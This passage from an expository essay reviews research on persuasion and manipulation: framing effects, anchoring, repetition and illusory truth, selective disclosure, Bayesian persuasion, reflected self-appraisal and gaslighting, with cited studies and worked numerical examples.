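Other researchers have questioned whether the metaphor has any effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and, for some participants, removed other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the city having "succumbed" to crime. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment. The first three were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the last had 1,026 participants. On a scale from 0 (both preferred measures were social reforms) to 2 (both were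 enforcement), the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version. Reading about crime shifted opinion toward enforcement whichever version people read. In the American experiment that measured views before and after, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that opinion on crime had changed in the meantime. In 2011, for example, people saw neighbourhood watch schemes as a form of enforcement, but by 2014 they saw them as closer to social reform. After accounting for such changes, the researchers again found that the metaphors made a difference. The explanation is plausible, but a finding that depends on how researchers classify one answer out of five cannot be very strong. Flusberg and colleagues, who include Thibodeau, cite pooled results showing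 that metaphors are only slightly more persuasive than literal language. They also note that the beast and virus metaphors swayed Democrats and independents but not Republicans, who tended to favour enforcement either way.

### When it makes sense to respond to a frame

Tversky and Kahneman assumed that a rational person's preferences would not change with how the options are described. Druckman calls this requirement preference invariance and limits it to arbitrary features of a description. Responding to a frame may therefore be defensible, because a speaker's choice of words is often not arbitrary.

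In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can reveal background information, which they call information leakage. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was.

Suppose a patient learns that 90% of people survive an operation but does not know whether that is better than average for operations of its kind. Her surgeon quotes the survival rate for 80% of the safer-than-average operations and 40% of the riskier ones, and quotes the death rate for the rest. If safer and riskier operations are equally common, hearing a survival rate should raise her confidence that this one is safer than average from 50% to 67% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). She would be ignoring evidence if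 she treated "90% survive" and "10% die" alike.

If people use frames as evidence in this way, frames should affect them less when they already know the background. An experiment on basketball fits this prediction. People who knew little about the sport rated a player as more valuable if he "made 60%" of his free throws than if he "missed 40%". Fans, who knew that 60% is poor for a professional, rated him the same either way. The account also explains why people who read that "girls do just as well as boys at math" tend to conclude that boys are naturally better. Speakers normally compare something with the accepted standard, so the sentence implies that boys are the standard. The effect disappears when the sentence reads "girls and boys do equally well at math".

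David Mandel (2014) defends the people who faced the disease problem on different grounds. In ordinary conversation, a number often means "at least" that many. Someone who says they have two children to feed is not lying if they have three. On this reading, Programme A saves at least 200 people and perhaps more, whereas under Programme C at least 400 die and perhaps more. The two are then not equivalent, and it makes sense to prefer A to C. When Mandel added "exactly" to the options, the framing effect disappeared, but it survived when he added "at least". Other researchers have since reported conflicting results. The original problem also told people to assume the figures were exact scientific estimates, though participants may not have applied that to each number.

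Flusberg and colleagues side with the defenders, arguing that it is sensible to use whatever a message conveys beyond its literal content, even without being fully aware of doing so. This seems right for many frames, but it can't account for every case. For example, people who hear a list of someone's traits form a better impression if a good trait comes first, even when researchers tell them that a computer chose the order at random. Speakers often put the most important thing first, so it could be reasonable to draw conclusions from the order they choose, but a random order carries no information.

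Some framing effects also leave people plainly worse off, regardless of any hints in the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another group saw the combined figures, all 86 chose the better pair. In a version with smaller stakes, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse pair.

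### Speakers who choose the frame for its effect

The information-leakage defence holds only if the speaker's choice of frame depends on the facts. A second surgeon might quote the survival rate for every operation, safe or risky, because he has noticed that patients then agree more readily. His choice of words carries no information about the operation, so the patient's confidence should stay at 50%. But if she thinks he chooses his words as the first surgeon does, it rises to 67%. Her reasoning works well with most people she meets, and everything he told her is true, yet she ends up more confident than she should be.

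So an inference can be reasonable and still be easy to exploit. The defence shows that the listener need not be foolish, but it doesn't excuse a speaker who sends a signal he knows is uninformative. Whether he has manipulated her depends on how we define manipulation. If she knew how he talks to other patients, she could correct for it, so the exploitation works best when she doesn't.

Businesses have long chosen frames for their effect. Tversky and Kahneman describe a debate over whether American shops should pass the cost of processing credit cards on to customers. The credit-card industry asked that any price difference be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The prices would be the same, but "discount" makes the higher price seem normal. Customers mind giving up a discount less than paying a surcharge, so the "discount" label protects card use.

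Insurers can use a similar technique by describing a reduction in risk as the complete removal of a smaller risk. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of an imaginary vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. An insurance policy that covers fire but not flood can offer "full protection" against fire, though it only reduces the homeowner's overall risk of loss.

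### What limits framing

People respond less to a frame when they distrust its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave participants statements about government help for the poor that stressed either humanitarian concerns or the cost. Some thought the statement came from Colin Powell, a respected former general, and others thought it came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The frame changed opinions when the source was Powell but not Springer. Druckman therefore thinks most people use frames competently, taking guidance from speakers they have reason to believe. But relying on trust gives people little protection against a trusted doctor or friend who chooses words for their effect.

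Strong opinions also reduce framing effects, as they did for Republicans who read about crime. Knowledge protected the basketball fans from an equivalency frame, but it can make people more responsive to an emphasis frame in the news because they can more easily connect the frame with what they already know. Knowledge also fails to protect experts when they cannot apply it to the problem. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that this is why doctors responded to the wording in the cancer study.

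Framing effects often shrink or disappear when people must explain their reasoning before they choose, though some studies have found no benefit. But in the choice-blindness experiments, people who explained an answer falsely presented as their own, without noticing the switch, moved further towards it. This may be because people who haven't chosen yet can still find reasons for the other option, while people explaining an answer they believe is theirs are looking for support.

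Many people also seem to resist risky-choice frames better in a foreign language. In a 2012 study, native English and Korean speakers showed the usual framing effect when they read the problem in their own language, but not when they read it in a second one. One explanation is that people react less emotionally to words in a second language, which fits the finding that the difference is smaller for those who learned the language early in life.

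Researchers know much less about how long framing effects last. Some have faded quickly and others have persisted for several weeks, but Flusberg and colleagues found no systematic comparison. Most experiments also take place in a laboratory or an online survey, where participants read one description and answer immediately. That probably makes the effects look stronger than they are in ordinary life, where people often hear the same issue described in several ways.

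Druckman tested this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave people the disease problem and others like it, then showed some of them the opposite frame. Others discussed the problem in groups that included people who had read the other version. Both greatly weakened the framing effects and sometimes eliminated them, which suggests that restating a claim in the opposite frame could work as a defence. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found a similar pattern with emphasis frames. People who heard only one side's frame tended to follow it, while those who heard both tended to take the position that fitted their own values. Political opponents usually supply the other frame, but a patient who talks to one surgeon will hear it only if one of them thinks to mention it.

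## Anchors, repetition and one-sided facts

A number can pull people's estimates towards it even when it is plainly irrelevant to the question. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

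This effect is called anchoring, and the starting number is the anchor. People can also supply their own anchor, such as the result of the first few steps of a calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The first few steps produce a much larger number when the sequence starts with 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320.

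Many laboratories have since found large anchoring effects. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*) used four questions, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. They told some participants that it was longer than 1,500 miles and others that it was shorter than 6,000. All four questions produced an effect in each of the 36 samples, with averages between 1.2 and 2.4 SD. But these anchors were not arbitrary, since someone who hears that a distance is "longer than 1,500 miles" may reasonably suppose that it isn't 5,000. The result is therefore only weak evidence that arbitrary numbers, such as those from a wheel of fortune, affect estimates.

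Schley and Weingarten make the same distinction in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026), which pools 2,601 results. The average effect was 0.83 standard deviations and remained large after they corrected for unpublished failures. It was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number, measured something different from the answer, or happened to be nearby.

An earlier study had suggested that a nearby number, such as one in a restaurant's name, could affect what people would pay, so that they would spend more on a meal at Studio 97 than at Studio 17. In three studies reported in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020), David Shanks and colleagues found no reliable sign of such effects, although ordinary anchoring worked well. A replication listed in FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* tested another of the original claims,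 about sales estimates, and found an effect of 0.04 SD, compared with 0.30 in the first study.

So a persuader probably gains little by merely exposing people to numbers, but may gain a lot by getting them to consider a particular number as a possible answer. Sellers do this whenever they name a price. In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents a packet of information about a house and varied only the listing price. Agents who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations themselves. A listing price is usually some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents had some reason to use it. But a seller who inflates the price can exploit that, much as a surgeon can exploit a patient's reasonable response to a frame.

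### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust their estimate in the right direction and stop too soon. Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that people test whether the anchor could be right and so bring to mind facts that fit it. For example, someone asked whether African countries make up 65% of the United Nations' members might think of the many African countries they have heard of. A third possibility, scale distortion, is that an anchor changes what counts as a large number. After thinking about 6,000 miles, 3,000 miles may seem short.

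None of these explanations has held up well in every test. In 2019, Adam Harris and colleagues reported failing to replicate a key result supporting selective accessibility. Scale distortion should be brief, because each new number on the same scale would distort it again. But in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), Štěpán Bahník asked people to compare each of 13 objects with a random number before estimating anything. Each number still influenced the estimate for its object, despite the 12 other questions in between.

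The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust their estimates away from an anchor. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found a pattern consistent with adjustment, but also with anchors mattering more when people's estimates are noisy. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people adjust steadily in one direction away from the anchor. Several processes may produce the same result, and people will find it hard to correct for the one affecting them if they don't know which it is.

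### Denying the influence of an anchor

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, asked people whether an anchor had influenced them. They gave students an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935, which they said was random. Some students did something trivial with their number, such as checking the colour of its ink. Others said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians listed in the local phone book. The researchers then asked the students how many physicians the phone book listed.

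The effect was larger when the task required more attention. By a standard conversion, it was about 0.3 SD for checking the ink and 1.1 SD for comparing the number with the answer. Students who had no identification number estimated 221 physicians on average, and those who made the comparison estimated 755.

Of the students who had a number, 79% said writing it down had not affected their answer. Yet this group gave an average estimate of 322, about 100 more than students without a number. As in the stocking study, some of them may still have been right that they weren't influenced. Overall, students who gave higher estimates reported somewhat more influence. They may have had some insight into the effect, or they may have noticed that their answer was high and inferred that the number had raised it. They also thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves.

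Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever came closest to the right number of physicians, but the anchor had as much effect as before. They then warned some students that having a number in their heads, such as the identification number, could raise their estimates, and told them to be careful not to let this happen. Groups who received a correct warning before making the comparison still gave average estimates of around 500, compared with 219 for students who had no anchor. Another group, whose estimates had averaged 745, heard the warning after answering and could then revise them. They lowered their estimates, but not enough to remove the anchor's effect.

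The warnings may have had some effect. When the researchers wrongly told some students that large numbers lower people's estimates, those students gave an average of 641, well above the groups that received the correct warning. But someone who writes down 700 and learns that an anchor has inflated the figure still doesn't know whether to change it to 600 or 200. The students also seem to have applied the warning mainly to others, since those who received it late rated other people, but not themselves, as more susceptible.

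A later replication study, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024), also found that forewarning made no reliable difference to anchoring. Other methods of reducing the bias have worked better, and knowledge of the subject helps too. When Wilson and colleagues asked students how many countries belonged to the United Nations, the random number 1,930 raised estimates only among those who said they knew little about the subject.

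### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Repeating a statement tends to make people believe it more. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed this in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). On three occasions, two weeks apart, they gave students 60 plausible statements and asked how sure they were that each was true. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of these repeated statements on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, and ratings rose for false statements as well as true ones. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once stayed about the same.

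Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency, or how easily the mind processes something. A statement is easier to read and understand the second time, and people take that ease as a sign that the statement is true. If so, other ways of making a statement easier to process should also make it more believable. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text colour stood out clearly from the background.

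Relying on fluency can be reasonable. Independent speakers will tend to repeat the true version of a fact more than any particular false one, because there are many ways to get it wrong. People also seem to learn the connection between fluency and truth from experience. When Christian Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on material in which the easily processed statements were mostly false, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. But when one advertiser repeats a slogan 20 times, the later repetitions add no evidence because they come from the same source.

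Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. One of the false statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants read some of the statements, then rated the truth of both these and new ones. Finally, they took a test that showed which of the facts they knew, such as that the skirt is called a kilt.

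Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, they often rely on fluency and search their memory only when they don't rely on it. The second model fitted the ratings better. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the process, but the model would explain why people don't always use what they know when they judge a claim. Repetition may only have made the claim that Scots wear saris seem less false, without convincing anyone that it was true.

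Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010. They found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.49 standard deviations, and rated the same statements as truer the second time than the first by 0.39. Emma Henderson and colleagues (2021) ran a study of 567 participants whose plan a journal had approved in advance. On a 7-point truth scale, participants gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was largest within minutes of the first reading, and a small effect remained after a month.

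Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second showing increased perceived truth the most, with each later one adding less. Repetition does little for very implausible claims. After Doris Lacassagne and colleagues (2022) repeated statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square" five times, people rated them as slightly less false. Most of these experiments use trivia, which people have few feelings about and no reason to dispute, so they probably overstate how much repetition alone can change someone's politics or religion.

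As with anchors, people can notice the cue but miss its effect. They can tell that they have heard a slogan before, but few would give this as their reason for believing it. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg (2017) explained the illusory truth effect to participants and asked them to guard against it, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Keeping the claim and forgetting the source

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember who told them. People often remember a fact but forget where it came from. This is usually harmless, but it causes problems when the source was the reason to doubt the claim.

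In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could soon build an atomic submarine. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when the source was trustworthy, compared with 7% when it was not. Four weeks later, the figure had fallen to 12% for trustworthy sources and risen to 14% for untrustworthy ones.

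The gain became known as the sleeper effect. Forgetting the source was only part of the explanation, because many students could still name it if asked but no longer connected it with the claim. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the original difference back.

Later researchers often failed to find a sleeper effect, and in 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the studies to see when it occurs. The effect was most likely when the message was persuasive in itself and people learned only afterwards that the source was unreliable. Readers who don't know from the start that a text is propaganda miss the chance to argue with it as they read, and later have to remember to discount arguments they have already absorbed.

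Repetition makes this worse, because a claim can stay familiar after people forget who made it. A month after reading a rumour on a disreputable website, someone may think they have heard it from several places. Even labelling a claim as false requires repeating it. Ian Skurnik and colleagues (2005) told older adults that certain health claims were false, some of them once and some three times. The extra warnings helped at first, but after three days the adults were more likely to remember a claim as true if they had heard three warnings rather than one. Later studies have rarely found that corrections backfire like this, and people are normally better informed with a correction than without one.

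### True statements that mislead

A persuader can also mislead without saying anything false. Maillat and Oswald (2009), in *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, imagine a man who is seriously ill but terrified of needles. A friend gets him to go to the hospital for a promising new treatment without mentioning that it is given by injection. Everything the friend says may be true, and the treatment may well be in the man's interest, but he would have seen the decision differently if he had known about the injection.

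The effect of an omission is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether a food supplement works, and four were favourable and six unfavourable. A favourable result is twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, and an unfavourable one is half as likely. Each favourable study therefore doubles the odds that the supplement works, and each unfavourable one halves them. Before seeing any studies, a customer puts those odds at 1 to 1.

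- If the seller shows her only the four favourable studies, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%.
- If she sees all ten, the odds are 16 × (1/2)^6 = 1 to 4, which is a probability of 1/5, or 20%.

Her mistake is to treat the four studies as if they were all the evidence, or as if someone had picked them at random. She weighed them correctly, and the seller told her nothing untrue. If she knew that there were ten studies and that the seller would show her every favourable one, she could work out that the other six were unfavourable and arrive at 20% without seeing them. If she only suspected this, and thought it equally likely that there had been four studies or ten, the same four favourable results would leave her at about 51%, almost where she began.

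Real people would probably not reach 94%. Tversky and Kahneman described a problem with the same arithmetic, in which people draw balls from an urn to work out which of two colours makes up two-thirds of it. Each ball doubles or halves the odds, but people usually adjust their estimates much less than they should. They also pay too much attention to the proportions in the sample. Most think four red balls and one white are better evidence of a mostly red urn than 12 red and eight white, although the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the smaller sample and 16 to 1 for the larger. Similarly, four favourable studies out of four may impress people more than a larger, mixed set of results that supports the supplement more strongly.

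Consistency also makes people confident. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky (1996) gave people the background to legal disputes, then showed some of these people only one side's arguments. These readers knew they were missing the other side's case and had enough information to work out much of it, but they still leaned towards the side they had read. They were more confident but less accurate in predicting a jury's decision than people who had read both sides.

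### Selection neglect

In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that senders tended to reveal good results and withhold bad ones, but receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Economists have long argued that concealment should fail against a careful audience. If restaurants with good hygiene scores always display them, for example, customers should assume the worst about a restaurant that displays nothing.

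Selection neglect means judging from the evidence shown without correcting for what was left out. Benjamin Enke (2020) investigated its cause in *What You See Is All There Is*. He paid participants for accurately estimating an average. They made a first guess from one number, and a computer then chose which other numbers to show them based on whether those numbers agreed with the guess. The participants knew this rule, much as newspaper readers may know that their paper prefers stories its readers will like.

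Suppose each of six numbers is equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. A participant sees 110, 130 and 150, and knows that the computer hid the other three because they were below 100. The visible numbers average 130 and the hidden ones should average about 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 100.

Many of Enke's participants reported something like the 130. Others corrected for the missing numbers, so the average error combines people who adjusted properly with people who did not adjust at all. Further experiments suggested that for many in the second group, the missing numbers never came to mind. Participants were less likely to make the mistake when the calculation was simpler, which suggests that working on the visible evidence can keep people from asking what is missing. If so, a persuader who supplies many true facts may also make it harder for people to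 ask what he has left out. That possibility matters for AI systems that argue by presenting a lot of information.

### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

People who correct for selection can still be influenced. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call or which forensic tests to order. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

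With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. With a perfect one, the judge convicts only the guilty, or 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
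|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

No investigation could get the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. A particular result can raise or lower her estimate of the probability of guilt, but if she reasons correctly, her estimates across all results must average the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants, and the average probability of guilt among them is at least 50%, then 0.5 × *q* cannot exceed 0.3, so *q* is at most 0.6. The general limit is the starting probability divided by the standard of proof. If the judge required 90%, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most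 a third of cases.

The judge in this example is right about 70 defendants in 100 (she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the new information, while 30 innocent people are wrongly convicted. This result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or alter an unwelcome finding. A real prosecutor who could hide one would face a more suspicious judge.

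Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys (2024), in *Information Design with Frame Choice*, ask what happens when the target also has a cruder picture of the world than the persuader. A bank adviser wants a household to take a floating-rate loan, which is the better choice only if interest rates stay low. There is a 30% chance that they will, a 65% chance of a mild rise, which would make the loan a poor choice, and a 5% chance of a sharp rise, which would make it a terrible one. If the household understands all this, the adviser can get it to take the loan 60% of the time, as in the prosecutor's case.

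Now suppose the household thinks only of "low" and "high" rates, and pictures "high" as a mild rise. The adviser can then recommend the floating loan whenever rates are about to rise sharply, because the household doesn't consider a sharp rise as a separate possibility. The household takes the loan 70% of the time, including every time it would be ruinous.

Making the adviser explain the difference between a mild and a sharp rise would help in this case, but not in every case. A household whose idea of "high" rates already includes some fear of a sharp rise is warier of the floating loan than the facts justify. Evsyukova and colleagues give an example in which such a household takes the loan 57% of the time. The adviser would be glad to explain the difference, but doing so raises the figure to 60%, and all the extra loans are bad ones.

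### Persuading by interpretation

Sometimes everyone already has the same facts, and the persuader only suggests how to interpret them. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam (2021) analyse this in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, listeners accept an interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than their own interpretation does. They then use it to predict what will happen next, without allowing for the persuader's motives.

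Suppose a fund manager has beaten the market in five of the past ten years (years 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10). An investor assumes that the manager has the same chance of success every year and, before seeing the record, considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence of *s* successes and *f* failures is then *s*! × *f*! / (*s* + *f* + 1)!, where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For this record it is 1/2,772. The chance of success next year is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), or 50%.

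A salesman points out that the manager has won three years in a row and says that a new strategy after year 7 explains the streak. If so, the first seven years and the last three are separate records, with probabilities of 1/168 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/672. The full record is about four times as probable under the salesman's explanation as under the investor's own assumption, so she accepts his explanation. She now bases her prediction on only the last three years, which raises her estimate of the chance of success next year to 80%.

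The salesman chose year 7 after looking at the results. He could have placed the change after any of the first nine years, and most of those dates fit the record much less well. If the investor gives all nine equal weight, the average probability of the record is about 1/1,900, only one and a half times as high as under her original assumption. The record is therefore very weak evidence that the manager changed strategy.

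Hearing a rival persuader's interpretation wouldn't necessarily bring her closer to the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that competition favours interpretations that fit the past closely, and listeners tend to learn little from these. A rival might say that market conditions made each of the ten results inevitable, whoever was in charge. That story fits the record perfectly, but the investor learns nothing about the manager from it. The correct explanation may involve a lot of luck, and so fit any particular record rather badly.

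Kai Barron and Tilman Fries tested part of this theory in an experiment called *Narrative Persuasion*. Advisers offered investors explanations of a company's past results. Explanations that fitted the results better were more persuasive, and the advisers seemed to expect this, since they tailored their explanations to the results.

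## How self-assessment depends on what others seem to think

Other people's opinions also shape how people see themselves. The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley called the result the "looking-glass self" in *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902). We imagine how we appear to someone and what they think of it, then feel an emotion such as pride or shame. One of Cooley's examples is a man who boasts to one acquaintance about a sharp business deal that he would be ashamed to mention to another, even if neither has said anything about it.

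Cooley's man may be wrong about both acquaintances. What others think of someone, what that person believes they think, and what the person thinks of themselves can all differ. Psychologists call a belief about how others judge you a reflected appraisal. A singer might think she has a good voice and wrongly believe that her teacher finds it poor. Someone who wanted to damage her confidence could tell her that the teacher sighs whenever her name comes up, without criticising her singing himself or influencing the teacher.

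### Knowing what others think

In 1979, J. Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman reviewed the research on Cooley's idea. They found that people's views of themselves agreed closely with how they believed others saw them, but not consistently with how others actually saw them. In a 1981 study by Richard Felson, high-school football players' ratings of their own "football sense" and "mental toughness" had almost no correlation with their coaches' ratings of them.

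People misjudge what others think of them partly because others rarely tell them. *Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) cites evidence that people avoid giving bad news and are even reluctant to praise someone's personality openly. According to *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (2020), people are also often too busy planning what to say next to notice that a conversation partner likes them.

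Kenny and DePaulo pooled eight studies with 569 participants. In each study, people rated several others and guessed how those others rated them. Some participants went on mock dates in an imaginary restaurant, some interviewed each other for a job, and some had lived together for months. Because each person had several partners, the researchers could test separately whether people knew how they generally came across and whether they knew which particular people thought well of them.

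Participants were fairly good at judging how they came across in general. The correlation between the impression they thought they made and the one they actually made was 0.51 for traits such as intelligence and 0.47 for how much people liked them. They were poor at telling which people saw them especially favourably, with correlations of 0.13 for traits and 0.18 for liking.

Participants also thought they made much the same impression on everyone. Differences in how well they generally expected to come across accounted for 55% of the variation in their guesses. Differences between the people whose opinions they were guessing accounted for only 3% or 4%, although some of those people were harsher judges than others. In *Meta-Accuracy Among Acquainted Individuals*, Levesque later studied 15 groups of people who knew each other and also found that guesses about traits depended mostly on who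 was guessing.

### Which comes first

In Kenny and DePaulo's studies, how people saw themselves had an average correlation of 0.87 with how they thought others saw them, after a correction for measurement error. Cooley's theory that people adopt the opinions they think others hold of them predicts a strong correlation. But the same correlation would appear if people assumed that others shared their own opinion of themselves.

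Kenny and DePaulo think the second explanation is mostly right. If people were paying close attention to others' reactions, their guesses should have varied more from one partner to the next. Participants who were already socially anxious before the study tended to expect to make a bad impression. In 1983, George Bohrnstedt and Felson found that children who liked themselves assumed that other children liked them too. The data fitted better with self-esteem shaping beliefs about popularity than with the reverse.

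People assume their feelings about others are mutual. The more participants liked someone, the more they thought that person liked them, with an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between how much two people actually liked each other was only 0.21.

This evidence doesn't refute Cooley. Many of the participants were strangers who met for a few minutes, so they had little to learn from and little reason to revise an opinion of themselves they had held for years. Kenny and DePaulo accept that people can learn what others think of them if the message is repeated often enough, as it is for a child who is always picked last for teams.

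How sure people are of themselves also matters. In a 1984 experiment by William Swann and Robin Ely, participants met partners whose opinion of them contradicted their own. Over several conversations, the partners usually came to share the participants' view, especially when the participants were certain of it. The exception was when the partner was confident and the participant was unsure. A manipulator could therefore look for someone who already has self-doubts, or create some first.

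### False feedback that survives its correction

Researchers can make up a judgment of someone to test whether it changes that person's self-assessment, which correlations cannot show. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two such experiments with 204 female high-school students and undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers.

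The researchers then explained that they had chosen the results at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given good scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given bad ones. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the explanation also kept their false impressions of the participant, so hurt pride or vanity cannot fully account for the effect.

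Ross and colleagues suggested that people explain a result to themselves when they hear it. For example, a student with a high score may remember that her friends often confide in her. Her friends still confide in her after she learns that the score was false, so she still seems to have a reason to think she is perceptive. This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people who explained a false answer moved further towards it. When the researchers told people that the scores were false and also described how such impressions persist, the false self-assessments generally disappeared.

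Cathy McFarland and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2007. They found that it was weaker when they told participants that the whole test was a sham, not only the score. Someone who thinks the test was real can still wonder how well she would have done on it. But few people have a settled opinion of how well they can spot a fake suicide note, and a single false score would probably do less to change someone's view of their honesty or driving.

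### Gaslighting

Gaslighting attacks a person's confidence in their own judgment, which is part of how they assess themselves. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, best known from the 1944 film. In the film, Gregory secretly searches the attic for jewels, and his wife Paula notices the gaslights dimming downstairs. He tells her she is imagining it. He also hides things and accuses her of losing them, until she begins to think she is going mad.

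In an influential 2014 paper, *Turning up the Lights on Gaslighting*, the philosopher Kate Abramson describes gaslighting as trying, consciously or not, to make someone feel that their reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are so groundless as to seem crazy. For example, a woman who complains about a colleague's sexist behaviour may hear repeatedly that she is oversensitive and imagining things.

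In *On Gaslighting* (2024), Abramson describes a gaslighter as someone who cannot bear disagreement and wants the other person to stop being someone whose disagreement counts, whereas a liar usually wants someone to believe a particular falsehood. Gaslighters use their targets' love and trust against them. People have good reason to take a partner's or close friend's view of them seriously, so they cannot easily dismiss an accusation from them. Abramson also insists that gaslighting is something one person does to another, and resists applying the word to social structures. Whether an unwitting gaslighter is also a manipulator depends on the definition of manipulation.

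Psychologists have only recently proposed detailed models of how gaslighting works. In 2025, Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz described it as a form of learning from surprise. Suppose your partner flatly denies a conversation you clearly remember. You did not expect this from someone you trust, so you look for an explanation, and your partner tells you that your memory is unreliable. If this happens often enough, you learn to treat your confusion as a sign that something is wrong with you.

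The model is plausible, but researchers cannot ethically test it by gaslighting people for months. Much of the evidence comes from people who say they were gaslighted. In a 2023 study by Klein and colleagues, for example, 65 people described gaslighting in their romantic relationships. Such studies lack the partner's account and miss anyone whom gaslighting has completely convinced, since that person would not volunteer for a study of it.

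### How self-doubt can feed itself

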